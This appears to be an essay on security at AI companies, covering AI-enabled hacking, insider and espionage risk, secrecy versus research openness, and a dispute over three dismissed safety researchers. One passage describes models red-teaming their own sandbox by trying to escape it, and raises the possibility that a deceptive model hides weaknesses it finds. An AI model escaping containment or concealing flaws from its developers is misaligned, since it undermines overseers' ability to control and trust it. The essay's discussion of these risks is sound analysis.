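An AI model could act as the outsider in this survey and read thousands of job adverts in an afternoon. Models can also search software for flaws. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), argued that computers have separated skill from ability, which used to go together. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but whatever ability they had came from skill. Later, "script kiddies" attacked systems using other people's tools, which they didn't understand. AI now gives people with no skill far more ability.

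According to Schneier, current models can break into networks, steal data and deploy ransomware with little detailed direction, though they all do better when skilled people use them. He was responding to a joint warning from the national security agencies of the Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking countries. The agencies admitted that their advice to defenders wasn't new, only more urgent. Schneier didn't expect the safeguards that big AI companies build into their models to work in the long term, because people would share smaller open models without safeguards.

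Schneier doubted that anyone could build a model that knows only how to defend, because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Defenders do benefit from that knowledge. One of his readers, who had just spent six months using AI to improve a program, thought attackers would now find it much harder to do harm.

Another reader thought a huge increase in unskilled attackers wouldn't matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. That may be true of script kiddies who all use the same tool, but the argument is less convincing if an AI model can adapt its attack to each target.

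Finding flaws is also only part of the work. In Schoenmakers and colleagues' terms, AI can reduce the effort of investigating, but somebody still has to evaluate each result and decide what to fix first.

OpenAI also uses AI to test its precautions. 日本時事新聞 reports that groups of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the internet or break out of the isolated environment where it trains models. Few human red teams could work so persistently. The company can't rely on this alone, though, because a model that had learned to deceive its developers might not report every weakness it found.

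Most of an intelligence officer's methods would still work against a company with perfect software. The software wouldn't stop a contractor from publishing a revealing advert or a researcher from trusting the wrong friend, and searching the company's code won't reveal who has gambling debts. A model might help with these problems by comparing reports of chance encounters or by detecting that an employee keeps searching for their own name, as Hanssen did. But there would be few confirmed spies to train it on, and companies would rarely find out whether it was right.

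It would also need to read a lot of private information. OpenAI regards giving a model access to the company's Slack messages and source code as a major change in risk, even when the model is used for ordinary office work. A system that held every report about the staff's friendships, debts and travel would be one of the most valuable things in the company to steal.

Schneier's distinction between skill and ability can also apply to defenders. A company with excellent AI tools may have the ability to find flaws without employing anyone who has the skill. It could then perfectly search the systems that somebody thought to include, but its staff would be unlikely to ask about anything left out, such as the conference room.

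### What secrecy costs

Tighter security slows research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things incompatible with the security that superintelligence would require. But researchers move fast partly because they talk freely, and a team that can't hear about another team's failed experiment may repeat it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Advocates of tighter security reply that gradual changes now would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown after a major theft, which is probably right if a crackdown is coming anyway.

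Secrecy can also weaken outside scrutiny. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company later defended the decision by citing a "breach of trust".

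Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. Korbak had worked with outside evaluators on an investigation for which OpenAI was still developing its policies. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and said the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, reported it within minutes.

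Outsiders can't tell which side is right. If Wang's account is correct, ordinary access control would have prevented her part of the problem. Her case also matters for counterintelligence, which depends on people reporting their own mistakes quickly. The three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also help security, because a vague rule does little to deter a spy, who intends to break it anyway, but makes careful and honest people say less.

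Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to limit access for outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR. The three asked the company to keep its chief executive Sam Altman's public promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Secure reading rooms could make such a promise easier to keep, since a company less afraid of leaks may let auditors see more.

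A secure room doesn't help whistleblowers, who need to get information out. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) groups Robert Hanssen, who sold secrets to Moscow, with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who gave them to journalists. All three look alike to someone whose job is to protect the files. But an independent body that could receive secrets and act on complaints might persuade some would-be leakers not to go to the press, though it would not have stopped Hanssen.

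Suspicion also tends to fall on foreign-born staff. Pistillo and colleagues list five insiders with access to classified information, and all were US citizens, so excluding foreigners doesn't keep spies out. Such jobs generally require citizenship, so the list doesn't show that foreigners are less likely to spy. The best-known prosecutions at AI companies involve a Chinese and a Saudi engineer, although the Saudi engineer has pleaded not guilty and faces no espionage charge.

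Treating all foreign-born employees as suspects would waste investigators' time because, as with random polygraph tests, nearly everyone under suspicion would be innocent. It could also drive away the people a company most needs to hear from. Grant notes that a foreign government may force someone to introduce an intelligence officer to a friend. A researcher whose family is under that sort of pressure is more likely to ask for help from an employer who doesn't already suspect them.

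Los Alamos employed more than 100 Chinese nationals in 2021, and nearly 400 people from other countries on the sensitive list. Its counterintelligence director said the laboratory didn't want to rule out hiring from any country if it could manage the risk. But it gives foreigners a security clearance only if they become US citizens. An AI company that copied this rule might have to remove some of its best researchers from its most important projects.

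Competition makes all of this harder to fund. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to its rivals. It wants shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that companies will probably need government help with incentives and expertise, though government involvement has its own risks.

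Shared rules would be easier to enforce for facilities and equipment than for staff behaviour. An inspector can check in a day whether a company has a secure room and whether its training computers connect to the internet. It would take much longer to find out whether researchers will tell anyone when they meet a friendly stranger at a conference.
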